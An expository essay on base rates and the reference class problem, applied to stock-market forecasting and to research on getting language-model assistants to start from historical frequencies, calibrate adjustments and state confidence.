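Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman discussed a school-curriculum project for which the outside view had given a very accurate forecast, but he called the accuracy a fluke and claimed only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. The method has nonetheless entered professional practice. PMI's *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to use it for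 non-routine projects, in addition to traditional methods.

### The reference class problem

Kahneman's claim depends on choosing the class well, and philosophers have long disagreed about how to do that, a difficulty known as the *reference class problem*. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn pointed out that every event has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He gave the example of estimating the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty have one survival rate and consumptives have another, and nothing about John Smith determines which rate is his.

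Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule is sensible but gives no way to decide how much reliability to give up for a closer match. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off for a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales. The publisher can best estimate the distribution of sales for hardcover novels in general, but they are a very mixed group. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new book could easily sell more or less than any of them. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

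On the usual reading, Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. Suppose an index has risen in 56% of Julys and in 62% of months that follow a sharp fall, but no July has yet followed a sharp fall. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible in such cases. In practice, a forecaster would probably say something near 60% and admit that the two rates do not determine that figure.

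Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem arises in versions of all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a frequency, a degree of belief, or a physical tendency. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that a probability is always a probability given some condition. An assistant can follow this advice by naming the reference class whenever it gives a base rate.

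The available reference classes may not support any single number. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, Levi (2010) distinguishes base rates that people must adopt as their probability from those they may adopt but don't have to. Levi also allows probability judgements to remain indeterminate.

### How the horizon changes the answer

For a broad share index, a simple formula shows how the chance of a gain depends on the horizon. It uses the *log return*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final value to the starting value, which is above zero when the index gains. Log returns are convenient because they add across periods, so the log return over ten years is the sum of the ten yearly ones.

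Assume that yearly log returns are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Over *T* years the means add up to μ*T*. The variances add up to σ²*T*, so the standard deviation is σ√*T*. The chance that the total is above zero is therefore

P(gain) = Φ(μ*T* / (σ√*T*)) = Φ((μ/σ)√*T*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The expected gain grows in proportion to time but the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of time, so a positive average becomes more dominant as the horizon lengthens.

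With a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 16%, μ/σ is 0.5. A year has roughly 252 trading days, so for one day √*T* is 0.063, and Φ(0.5 × 0.063) is 51.3%.

The table compares the formula with the record of the S&P 500. The daily figure, for 1951 to 2024, comes from Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025). The figures for months and single years since 1926 come from Investment Guide Monthly, and the figures for longer periods come from A Wealth of Common Sense.

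| Horizon | Chance of a gain from the formula | Share of past periods with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| One month | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| One year | 69.1% | about 75% |
| Five years | 86.8% | 87% |
| Ten years | 94.3% | 96% |
| Twenty years | 98.7% | 100% |

The formula is close at five years and beyond but too low for a month, probably because it assumes a normal distribution. A few violent months inflate the standard deviation, so most months are calmer than it suggests, and in a calm month even a small upward drift makes a rise noticeably more likely than a fall. *Long-Horizon Returns* (2017) found that log returns come closer to a normal distribution as the horizon grows from one year to 30, which fits the better match at the bottom of the table. The assumed mean and standard deviation are not the main reason for the error. Over the past century the American market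 returned about 10.1% a year, a log return of 9.6%, with a standard deviation of roughly 19%, and the ratio of those figures is also close to 0.5.

*Searching For Lost Decades in U.S and Global Equities* (LeBaron, 2010) tested the same formula on 209 years of American returns. LeBaron drew years at random from the record, with repeats allowed, to build 250,000 years of simulated history. After inflation, shares lost value in 12.0% of the simulated decades, compared with 11.8% under the formula. Without adjusting for inflation, the simulated figure was 7.2%.

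The answer also depends heavily on the average return the forecaster expects. In LeBaron's simulations, the chance of losing money over a decade was about 5% with an average return of 10% a year, but 18.6% with an average of 6%. A forecaster who relies on a count of past decades implicitly assumes that future returns will average what past returns did.

A loss over twenty years is possible despite the 100% in the bottom row. LeBaron still put the chance near 5%, apparently after inflation. Of Dollars and Data found one twenty-year period since 1871 in which American shares lost value after inflation, from June 1901 to May 1921. Japanese shares peaked in 1989 and did not reach a new high until 2024.

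### Why an index is a poor guide to a single stock

The figures in that table don't apply to a single stock. Single stocks are far more volatile than the market, and higher volatility lowers the chance of a gain even when the average return is the same.

Bessembinder (2018), in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, gives the example of a stock that rises or falls by 20% in each period with equal probability, so its average return is zero. After two periods it is up 44% with a probability of one quarter, down 4% with a probability of one half, and down 36% with a probability of one quarter. The chance of a loss is 75%, but the average return is still zero because the less likely gain is large enough to offset the losses.

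The formula gives the same result. If a stock's monthly returns have mean *m* and standard deviation σ, its average monthly log return is approximately ln(1 + *m*) − σ²/2. When σ is large enough to make this negative, a gain becomes less likely over longer horizons. Bessembinder simulated stocks with an average return of 0.5% a month. With a monthly standard deviation of 4%, the chance of a gain rose from 64% over one year to 87% over ten. With a standard deviation of 16%, it fell from 44% to 29%.

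Real stocks are about that volatile. Bessembinder examined nearly 26,000 American stocks from 1926 to 2016, and their monthly returns had a standard deviation of 18.1%, compared with 5.4% for the market as a whole. Stocks rose in 48.4% of months and 56.3% of decades, counting only the part of each decade in which a stock was listed. Over their whole time on the market, 49.5% made money for someone who bought at the start and reinvested the dividends, and the most common result was a loss of nearly everything.

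The market did well because a few stocks did extremely well. The average lifetime return was above 18,000%, while the median was −2.3%. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) updates these figures to 2025, reporting that 48.2% of stocks gained and that the median return was −6.9%.

If an assistant answers a question about one stock over ten years with the index's 96%, it is using the wrong reference class. The figure for single stocks is 56%, and even that covers companies of every size and age.

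### Combining a narrow class with a broad one

Often the closest cases are few and the plentiful cases are only loosely similar. A forecaster can use both by treating the broad class as a number of extra cases. If the outcome occurred in *k* of *n* close analogues, and the broad class has a rate *b*, the combined estimate is

(*k* + *wb*) / (*n* + *w*),

where *w* is the number of cases that the broad rate counts for.

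Suppose an index rose in 7 of the 10 past months that most resembled the present one. The broad rate is the formula's 55.7% for any month, and the forecaster gives it the weight of 50 cases. The estimate is (7 + 50 × 0.557) / (10 + 50) = 34.85 / 60, or about 58%, compared with 70% from the ten analogues alone. If the true rate were 55.7%, seven or more rises in ten months would still occur 28% of the time, so the analogues are weak grounds for moving far from the broad rate.

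The weight expresses a belief about how much narrow classes differ from one another. In the standard model behind this formula, the true rates of the narrow classes follow a beta distribution around the broad rate, with a variance of *b*(1 − *b*) / (*w* + 1). With a weight of 50, the true rates then typically differ from 55.7% by about 7 percentage points. Someone who thinks market conditions make a bigger difference should choose a smaller weight. The estimate is 63% with *w* = 10 and 56% with *w* = 200.

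Ideally, a forecaster has counts for many narrow classes and sets the weight *w* according to how much their rates vary beyond what chance would produce. Without such counts, the weight is a judgement, and an assistant can try several values to see how much the estimate changes. The weight matters less as the narrow class grows. With 70 rises in 100 analogues and a weight of 50, for example, the estimate is 65%.

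The formula corrects only for the small number of analogues. If the forecaster picked the ten months because they supported a hunch, the 7 in 10 is biased, and giving it any weight above zero leaves some of that bias in the estimate.

### Faults that make a base rate misleading

*Survivorship* is the loss of failed cases from the data. Of the stocks in Bessembinder's 2018 study that were still trading at the end of 2016, 64.1% had gained value since they entered the data. Among those that an exchange had removed from its list, the share was 9.8%. Someone who takes a list of today's companies and looks up their histories will therefore get a rate well above the 49.5% for all stocks. (Companies that left through mergers did better than the survivors, so missing cases do not always make the rate too high.)

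Survivorship bias can affect whole markets too. The United States has the best-known share record partly because its market did so well, and critics have called it a "lucky survivor". Dzemski, Farago and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Run Stock Return Distributions*, compared its record with a pool of 21 countries from 1900 to 2020. They estimated the after-inflation return that an investor would beat in 95% of 30-year periods. It was a gain of 14% for the United States and a loss of 55% for the pool, but the plausible range for the American figure was from a loss of 57% to a gain of 204%. After they adjusted for having compared many countries, the American record did not differ significantly from the pool. Tests with so little data would miss even large differences, so the question remains open.

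The data are scarce because long periods overlap. The 1,200 months in a century contain 1,081 ten-year windows, but only ten fit without overlapping. A single crash can appear in 120 of the windows. A claim that 96% of ten-year periods showed a gain is therefore based on something closer to ten independent cases than the thousand it seems to describe.

Counting overlapping windows uses the data somewhat better, but Dzemski and colleagues prove that no method can overcome the shortage of data, including methods that build long returns out of monthly ones. Any error in the estimated monthly average is multiplied by the number of months in the horizon. In the example with a standard deviation of 16%, a century of data leaves a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the yearly mean of 8%. The chance of a gain is therefore higher over ten years than over one month, but much less certain.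 Putting the two ends of that range into the formula gives a chance between 83% and 99% over ten years and between about 53% and 58% over one month.

Conditions can also change during the period a base rate covers. In Bessembinder's 2026 update, the share of stocks that beat Treasury bills averaged 61.2% per decade over the first six decades and 47.9% over the last four. One reason was a surge in listings of small, young companies in the 1970s and 1980s, many of which did not survive. A forecaster who pooled the whole century would overstate a typical stock's chances under recent conditions. The share of days on which the index rose was steadier, staying between 51.3% and 54.9% in every decade from the 1970s on, according to Crestmont Research. Whether to drop old data therefore depends on the outcome being forecast, and dropping it always leaves fewer cases.

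The hardest fault to detect from the final number is a reference class chosen after seeing the results. For example, the S&P 500 rose in July in 47% of the years before 2006, which was the second-lowest share of any month according to E*TRADE, and in 16 of the 20 years since. A forecaster who treats the recent Julys as a separate class because of this difference is making that mistake.

A formal criterion might even appear to justify the split. A University of Kent blog post describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to choose between reference classes with Akaike's information criterion. The criterion is 2*p* − 2 ln *L*, where *p* is the number of rates estimated and *L* is the probability of the observed outcomes under those rates. Lower is better, and each extra class adds 2 to the score, so it must reduce −2 ln *L* by more than 2 to be worth including. A single rate for all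 69 Julys scores 96.5, and separate rates for the earlier and later years score 91.8, so the criterion favours the split.

But this use of the criterion assumes the dividing year was fixed in advance, and here the streak suggested it. If July's true rate were 56.5% throughout, the chance of 16 or more rises in 20 years would be about 2.6%. Someone who looked through twelve independent calendar months with that same rate would find at least one such streak 27% of the time. Being free to choose the starting year raises the chance further. The best protection is to choose the reference class before counting. A forecaster who has already counted can report the rates for several reasonable classes.

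### When no usable base rate exists

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are essentially unique. Their examples from 1977 were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. An assistant has no usable base rate in any of these situations:

- The question is too vague to count. Nobody could go through past cases and mark which ones "went well".
- There are no past cases.
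- The cases are too few or too unlike the present one. Three analogues move a broad rate with a weight of 50 by about 3 percentage points at most. Without a broad rate to fall back on, they leave almost every probability open.
- The process that produced the cases has changed, and too few cases have accumulated since.
- Nobody recorded the outcome, or the records leave out the failures.

People tend to conclude too soon that a problem has no base rate. Kahneman and Lovallo describe a strong tendency to consider problems unique, but people can often find a reference class once they look for one. *Bias busters* (Koller and Lovallo, 2018) gives the example of Kalev Sepp, a former American special-forces officer. In 2004, Sepp worked alone for little more than 36 hours to build a reference class of 53 past counterinsurgency conflicts, which he used to inform American strategy in Iraq.

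Redefining the quantity can also help in finding a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky noted that although the costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, the percentages by which those costs exceeded their budgets are comparable.

A person might ask whether the price of a cryptocurrency token that launched last week will be higher in 30 days. The question is precise, but the token has not yet traded for 30 days, so its own history cannot supply a base rate. The natural reference class is earlier token launches rather than shares, because a share is a claim on a company's profits and a token may not be a claim on anything. A count of every launch in some past period would give a base rate for new tokens in general, although a rate from a boom might not apply in a slump. The count must include tokens that later disappeared, so a list of tokens that still trade today would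 not be enough. If the assistant cannot find a complete count, it has no usable base rate, and it can tell the person which count is missing. Whether it should offer a rough probability anyway depends on what the person would do with it.

Some questions about an unprecedented policy can pass the test even when others fail it. Suppose a government plans to abolish cash entirely. "Will this work?" is too vague for anyone to count past cases. "Will tax evasion fall within two years?" is more precise, but no country has tried the policy. India's sudden withdrawal of its two largest banknotes in 2016 is a single case, and it left other cash in use. Governments also estimate evasion rather than record it. "Will the government finish the change by its announced date?" does have a base rate, because many large public programmes have had announced dates, and someone can look up how many met them.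 The assistant could give that rate for the deadline and say that it has none for the effect on evasion.

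## Making a model start from the base rate and adjust by the evidence

Once an assistant has a base rate, it still has to decide how far the details of the case should move its answer. Suppose the chance of a rise in any month is 55.7%, the formula's figure for a broad share index, and the latest news contains an encouraging signal. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to apply to *odds*, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

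posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The base rate of 55.7% gives prior odds of 0.557 / 0.443, or 1.257. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the signal, is the share of rises it preceded divided by the share of falls it preceded. If the signal appeared before 33% of rises and 30% of falls, the ratio is 1.1. The posterior odds are then 1.257 × 1.1 = 1.383, which is a probability of 1.383 / 2.383, or 58%.

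An answer of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and reaching them would take a signal about 3.2 times as likely before a rise as before a fall. Twelve signals with a ratio of 1.1 each would be roughly enough, but multiplying their ratios is correct only if the signals are independent of one another both among the months that rose and among the months that fell. Five articles about the same interest-rate cut are one signal, and an assistant that counted them as five such signals would say 67% instead of 58%.

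Even a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is hard to establish. With 100 years of monthly data, containing 668 rises and 532 falls, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.92 to 1.30, which includes 1, the ratio for a useless signal. The posterior probability of a rise could therefore range from 54% to 62%.

The choice of base rate can matter more than the signal. The S&P 500 has risen in 62.7% of months since 1926, and starting from that rate, the same signal raises the estimate to 65%. Changing the base rate moves the answer by about 7 percentage points, while the signal moves it by only about 2.

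Exaggerating worsens the expected Brier score far more than a small correct adjustment improves it. If the true chance is 58%, answering 58% instead of 55.7% improves the score by about 0.0005, while answering 80% instead of 58% worsens it by 0.048.

### Shrinking a prediction towards the average

For quantities such as sales or returns, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a similar correction in *Intuitive Prediction*. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the average of the reference class accordingly:

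corrected prediction = average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − average),

where *r* is the correlation between such estimates and the outcomes. Suppose that companies of a certain kind increase their revenue by 5% a year on average, and that glowing news about one of them suggests 25%. If *r* is 0.3, the corrected prediction is 5 + 0.3 × 20, or 11%. If the news has no predictive value, the prediction falls all the way back to 5%.

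The correction is needed because an intuitive estimate tends to be as extreme as the evidence looks. If a company's news is among the best 5%, an intuitive estimate is likely to place its growth among the best 5% too, which would be justified only if news predicted growth perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to the chance of a rise. Under the assumptions behind the 55.7% figure, if a signal has a correlation of 0.1 with monthly returns and is one standard deviation above its average, the chance of a rise is about 60%. For the chance to reach 80%, the correlation would have to be about 0.56, which means the signal would explain nearly a third of the variation in monthly returns. The linear regressions that Brou and Luger tested predicted returns less accurately than the historical average did.

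### How far models neglect base rates

*Base-rate neglect* means giving the details of a case so much weight that the frequency in the reference class hardly affects the answer. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to judge from a short description whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. They told some people that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that it was 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. People gave nearly the same answers in both conditions, although the prior odds differed by a factor of 5.4.

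Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked several models a base-rate question from the same research, 100 times each. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time, while Claude 3 Opus never did. Only a tenth of Claude's answers matched the typical human mistake, and the rest were wrong in other ways. Much stronger models have since replaced these four. The question is also an easy test in some respects. Psychologists have written about such puzzles for decades, so a model may recognise it, and it includes the base rate, which people asking about their savings seldom provide.

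A forecasting task in the same study is closer to ordinary use. The models predicted the next values of a random series from a chart of 40 past values. For a series that tends to return to its average, the best forecast of the next value is the average plus ρ times the latest value's deviation from it, where ρ is the persistence of the series. This is Kahneman and Tversky's correction with the latest value as the evidence. Forecasts from the larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) implied roughly the right persistence. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study classes as smaller, overestimated it, so their forecasts stayed too close to the latest value.

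*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 30 biases of judgement, including base-rate neglect. The models answered in probabilities, in steps of 10 percentage points, to questions with and without a potentially misleading detail. In one question, they estimated the chance that a new line of cleaning products would succeed. The misleading version added that a rival had just raised its market share by 25% with a similar line.

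Such details moved the three models' estimates by 2.7 to 7.7 points on average, and Huang and colleagues classed about a fifth of the responses as biased. Their overall figures combine base-rate neglect with 29 other biases. Not every shift is a mistake, because a rival's success is some evidence, though weak, that the product will sell. But a move from 50% to 60% implies a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is a lot to infer from one company's success.

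### Asking for the base rate in the prompt

The easiest remedy is an instruction, but general instructions to be careful or rational have worked poorly. When Huang and colleagues told the models to think carefully and use only objective facts, accuracy on the judgement questions fell by 4.4 points. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors, as Bini and colleagues did, raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by about 3 points, an effect only marginally distinguishable from chance.

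More specific instructions might work better. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. It used 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, on topics including elections, conflicts, the weather and financial markets.

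With the control prompt, the model had to give only a probability. With the "base rate first" prompt, it also had to give the historical frequency of similar events and adjust it for the circumstances of the case. With the "frequency-based" prompt, it had to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. The table shows the change in the Brier score compared with the control, so negative figures are improvements.

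| Prompt | Change in the main analysis | Change in a simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033* | +0.028* |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts.

The two analyses lead to different conclusions about whether the base-rate prompts helped. The simpler one treats all the forecasts as independent, although four models answered the same 100 questions and probably did badly on many of the same ones. The main analysis allows for this, so it is more credible. If the improvements are real, they would be worth having, because the models' average Brier scores of 0.208 to 0.227 were only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

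Asking for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts worse. Bayes' rule is the correct way to adjust a base rate, but it requires likelihood ratios, and the explanation may be that a model without data has to make them up. Three made-up pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 55.7% to 81%. Consistent with this explanation, the models' forecasts were on average 19.9 points away from 50% with the Bayesian prompt and 13.4 points away with the control.

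In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. Combining "base rate first" with an instruction to reason step by step had no effect on the Brier score. After correcting for the number of prompts, they found no combination that significantly improved the score. A prompt written by expert forecasters, which asked for odds under several hypothetical conditions, worsened the score by 0.023 in the main analysis.

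These models are about two years old. Current models may recall frequencies more accurately, and they may look for a base rate without being told to, in which case the prompt would help less. The base-rate prompts also made the models supply the frequency themselves, so the experiment tested whether asking a model for a base rate helps, not whether giving it a correct one does.

### Supplying past cases and limiting the range

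A system can instead look up similar past cases and put their outcomes in the prompt. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) describes such a system for stocks, currencies and cryptocurrencies. A language model chooses one strategy from a pool of trading strategies for the next five days, and that strategy determines what to buy.

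The system first summarises the last 22 trading days as a list of numbers and finds the past periods with the most similar summaries. It then looks up how each strategy performed after those periods and averages the results, giving more weight to closer matches. For example, suppose three past periods have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and a strategy returned 2%, −1% and 4% after them. The weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, so the estimate is 0.9% − 0.4% + 0.6%, or 1.1%. The matched periods serve as a small reference class for each decision. The language model receives these records along with a description of the current market.

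Early versions of the prompt let the model infer returns outside the range of the retrieved records, and its answers were often overconfident. The final prompt included three restrictions:

- The model must not predict returns beyond those in the records.
- If there is little evidence for the current conditions, it must use the historical average.
- It must not prefer a new strategy unless the estimated advantage exceeds a set margin.

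If each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, two equally good strategies can appear to differ by up to 2ε. Asadi and Safabakhsh therefore require a margin of more than 2ε before switching strategies. By the same principle, an assistant would not adjust a base rate for a signal whose likelihood ratio could easily be 1.

Over five versions of the prompt, the average error of the model's estimates fell from about 18% to 11%. But Asadi and Safabakhsh measured the error on the same validation data that they used to refine the prompt, so the 11% is probably too low. The versions may also have differed in other ways. In the final test on stocks, the system returned 34%, compared with 26% for the best single strategy. That test was one run on one set of stocks, and it does not isolate the effect of the restrictions.

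A range limit also prevents the model from ever predicting a record loss, because a record loss is outside the observed range until it happens. The weakness of the historical-average rule is that the prompt does not define how little evidence is too little. The weighted formula for combining a narrow reference class with a broad one avoids this problem by moving the estimate gradually towards the broad rate as the number of close cases falls.

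Retrieving similar periods does not always give the forecaster a base rate. *History Rhymes* (Khanna, Berger and colleagues, 2025) matches each day to five earlier days with similar news, inflation, unemployment, growth and interest rates. The forecaster receives a numerical summary of the news from those days, but not a count of what the market did next. It is a logistic regression rather than a language model.

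Khanna and colleagues trained the model on the S&P 500 from 2007 to 2023 and tested it on Apple and Exxon Mobil shares in 2024. It was the only one of five versions to make money on both. For Apple, its annualized Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was 0.95, although only 47% of its trades made money. Over one year, a ratio of 0.95 is less than one standard error above zero, so luck could easily explain the profit. In cross-validation on the earlier data, its Sharpe ratio was 1.55, compared with 1.99 for a version that used only market figures and no retrieval.

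### Changing the model itself

Developers can also train a model to make smaller adjustments. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* does this with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, by showing it many series of past values, each paired with the forecast it should have made. The method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small added set, typically less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

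The first experiment used artificial series like those in Bini and colleagues' forecasting task. The average and persistence of each series are known, so the correct forecast is too. The researchers trained the model on about 30,000 examples and tested it on new series. They measured overreaction by comparing changes in a forecast with the error that followed. Before training, on series with no persistence, the outcome was on average a further 0.46 units below the forecast for each unit the model had raised it. After training, the figure was 0.07, not significantly different from zero. The improvement was similar for series with more persistence.

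The second experiment used the monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, without names or dates. The model trained on returns from 2001 to 2011, and the test covered 2016 to 2024. Before training, if a stock's return in the latest month was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher. After training, the same 10-point difference made the forecast 1.2 points lower, in line with a tendency for stocks with high recent returns to fall back.

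This is strong evidence that training can remove the tendency to extend recent trends, which Chen and colleagues could not do with instructions. The evidence that the new forecasts are good is weaker, because the coefficients measure how forecasts respond to past returns, not how close they come to future ones. Nobody knows the correct forecast for real shares, so the model trained on the returns that followed, which are mostly noise. It could also have learned a pattern specific to 2001 to 2011. Most questions that people ask an assistant have no comparable set of correct answers.

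Another approach alters the model's internal activity while it answers. Huang and colleagues estimated a direction in that activity associated with biased judgement and subtracted it, which reduced biased judgements by about 28%. Subtracting random directions worked almost as well, so much of the reduction may have come from disturbing the model rather than removing a specific bias. The method also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other tests by 19 points.

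### Starting from a market price

For some events, a market price is a better starting point than a historical count. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. That price already reflects what traders know about the event, including any base rate they have considered. An assistant that starts from the price should adjust only for evidence the price does not reflect, because news that every trader has read then has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

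In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) examined when models forecast better than market prices. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to forecast 150 events on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, at five points between the opening and closing of each market. The models made forecasts with and without web search, and could not see the prices. The researchers measured performance with the *Brier skill score*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model did better than the market.

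With search, no model beat the market overall. Claude came closest, with a skill score of −0.07, but it scored +0.17 just after the markets opened and −0.83 just before they closed. Early prices may reflect only a few trades, which would leave useful public information for a model to find.

The results also depended on how certain the market was. The table shows Claude's skill score in three price ranges, and what happened when its forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points.

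| Market's probability | Skill score, all forecasts | Large disagreements | Share that Claude won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | +0.30 | 68 | 80.9% |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | +0.07 | 52 | 65.4% |
| Below 10%, or above 90% | −0.69 | 81 | 19.8% |

When the market was nearly certain and Claude strongly disagreed, Claude was therefore usually wrong. Its success in uncertain markets is less conclusive than it looks. The same event can appear up to five times, so the 68 disagreements may come from far fewer events. And 73% of all events did not happen, so a model that leaned towards "no" might have been right in many of its disagreements. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error and warn against treating the pattern as a trading rule.

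Because the skill score is a ratio, it exaggerates losses in nearly certain markets. If the market's Brier score is 0.03 and the model's is 0.05, the skill score is −0.67, although the difference is only 0.02. In an uncertain market, Brier scores of 0.25 for the market and 0.175 for the model differ by 0.075, but the skill score is only +0.30.

All ten models did worse than the market on financial and political events. Claude scored −0.61 on financial events but beat the market on sports (+0.29) and economic statistics (+0.16). Web search improved every model's overall score, but not its score in every category. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search (−0.005) but fell to −0.48 with it, so more text can apparently lead a model to adjust too far.

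An assistant could use these results to decide how much weight to give its own forecast. One method starts from the market's log odds and moves part of the way towards the model's. If the market's probability is 50% and the model's is 75%, moving halfway gives 63%. If the market's is 95% and the model's is 70%, moving a tenth of the way gives 94%. These weights are only illustrations, and someone would have to estimate real ones from past forecasts. Lee and colleagues hid the prices from the model, so their results are relevant to when to defer to a market but not to how well a model adjusts from a price it can see.

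Share prices do not provide this kind of anchor, because we cannot read the chance of a rise from a price of $62. Prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, imply a distribution of future share prices. But option prices include compensation for risk, so the probabilities they imply cannot be read directly as forecasts.

### A design for directional claims

The evidence so far suggests dividing the work. Models are unreliable at inventing frequencies and likelihood ratios, and code can count them. An assistant for questions such as "Will the index rise next month?" could follow these steps:

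1. The model states the outcome, the horizon and the reference class before it sees any counts.
2. Code counts the cases in dated records and returns the rate, the number of cases and the period they cover.
3. The model cites these figures in its answer, and the rate is its forecast by default.
4. To depart from the rate, the model must name a specific piece of evidence and its source.
5. Code counts how often that kind of evidence preceded rises and falls. If the likelihood ratio could easily be 1, the forecast stays at the base rate.
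6. If no such records exist, the model may propose a ratio within a fixed limit, such as 1/1.5 to 1.5.
7. Code multiplies the odds and puts the resulting probability in the answer.

With a base rate of 55.7%, the limit in step 6 would keep the forecast between 46% and 65%. The signal with a ratio of 1.1 would fail step 5 even with a century of data, so the assistant would say 55.7% and could mention that the signal did not change the estimate.

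Researchers have tested only parts of this design, mostly in weaker forms. Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts asked for a base rate but did not supply a count. Asadi and Safabakhsh supplied records and set limits, but relied on the model to obey the limits rather than enforcing them in code. The closest test of naming evidence is one of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts, which asked for reasons for and against each outcome. It changed the Brier score by −0.009, which was not significant in the main analysis.

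The design can fail at the first step, when the model chooses a reference class. If it chooses an index for a question about a single stock, the code will return an accurate count for the wrong class, and the citation will make the error more convincing. A model that can request several counts might also keep the one that best supports its first guess. Recording every request would at least reveal this.

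A model required to cite evidence for its adjustment can nearly always find some, but that evidence may not be what produced the adjustment. A developer can check by removing the cited evidence from the prompt and asking again. If the model proposes the same adjustment with a new justification, the original evidence was probably not the reason. The code also needs to recognise overlapping evidence, or it will count five articles about one announcement as five separate reasons.

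A fixed limit can also give decisive evidence too little weight. Suppose the question is whether the index will finish the month higher, and it is already up 6% with two days left. With typical volatility, a rise is almost certain, but a limit of 1.5 would hold the forecast at 65%. The remedy is to change the reference class to months that were up by a similar amount at that point, so that the base rate already reflects the gain.

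Developers can test the adjustments by scoring every forecast against the base rate alone. If a model gives a forecast of 80% when the true chance is the base rate of 55.7%, about 130 independent forecasts would be enough to detect the harm, using the earlier standard of 80% power. If it correctly moves from 55.7% to 58%, detecting the benefit would take about 14,000. Developers can therefore find out fairly quickly that a model adjusts too far, but they will rarely be able to show that its small adjustments to a market forecast are worth making.

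## Stating confidence so that it matches the strength of the evidence

Suppose two assistants both put the chance that an index will rise next year at 70%. One has counted 70 rises in the past 100 years, and the other has found 7 rises in the 10 past years that most resembled this one. The *standard error*, which is the typical distance between a rate counted in a sample and the true rate, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

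where *p* is the counted rate and *n* is the number of cases. It is 4.6 percentage points for the 100 years and 14.5 for the 10 analogues. The 95% ranges run from 60% to 78% and from 40% to 89%. These ranges come from Wilson's method, which keeps every true rate that the count does not clearly contradict. Simply adding and subtracting about two standard errors would give the ten analogues an upper end of 98%, although three falls in ten years would be almost impossible at that rate.

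The difference matters when more evidence arrives. If prices rise in only three of the next ten comparable years, the ten-analogue estimate drops to 50%, while the 100-year estimate drops to 66%. Someone who has to act today can use 70% in both cases, but someone who can wait, or begin with a small sum, has more reason to do so when new evidence could easily change the estimate.

If the broad base rate is also near 70%, combining it with the analogues leaves the estimate near 70% and does not show how little evidence there is. The answer therefore needs a range and the number of cases. The assistant with the long record could say, "About 70%, because the index rose in 70 of the past 100 years. The long-run rate is probably between 60% and 78%." The assistant with the short record could say, "About 70%, but I found only 10 similar years, so the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%."

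It also needs a note on data quality, because the standard error does not reflect faults such as survivorship.

Ranges for quantities need more care because they can combine two kinds of uncertainty. A range around a 70% chance describes how well the assistant knows the chance, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. A range for next year's return also includes the ordinary variation in returns, so it stays wide however much data there is. Conformal correction can give the second kind of range the right coverage, but it does not separate out how much of the width comes from missing evidence.

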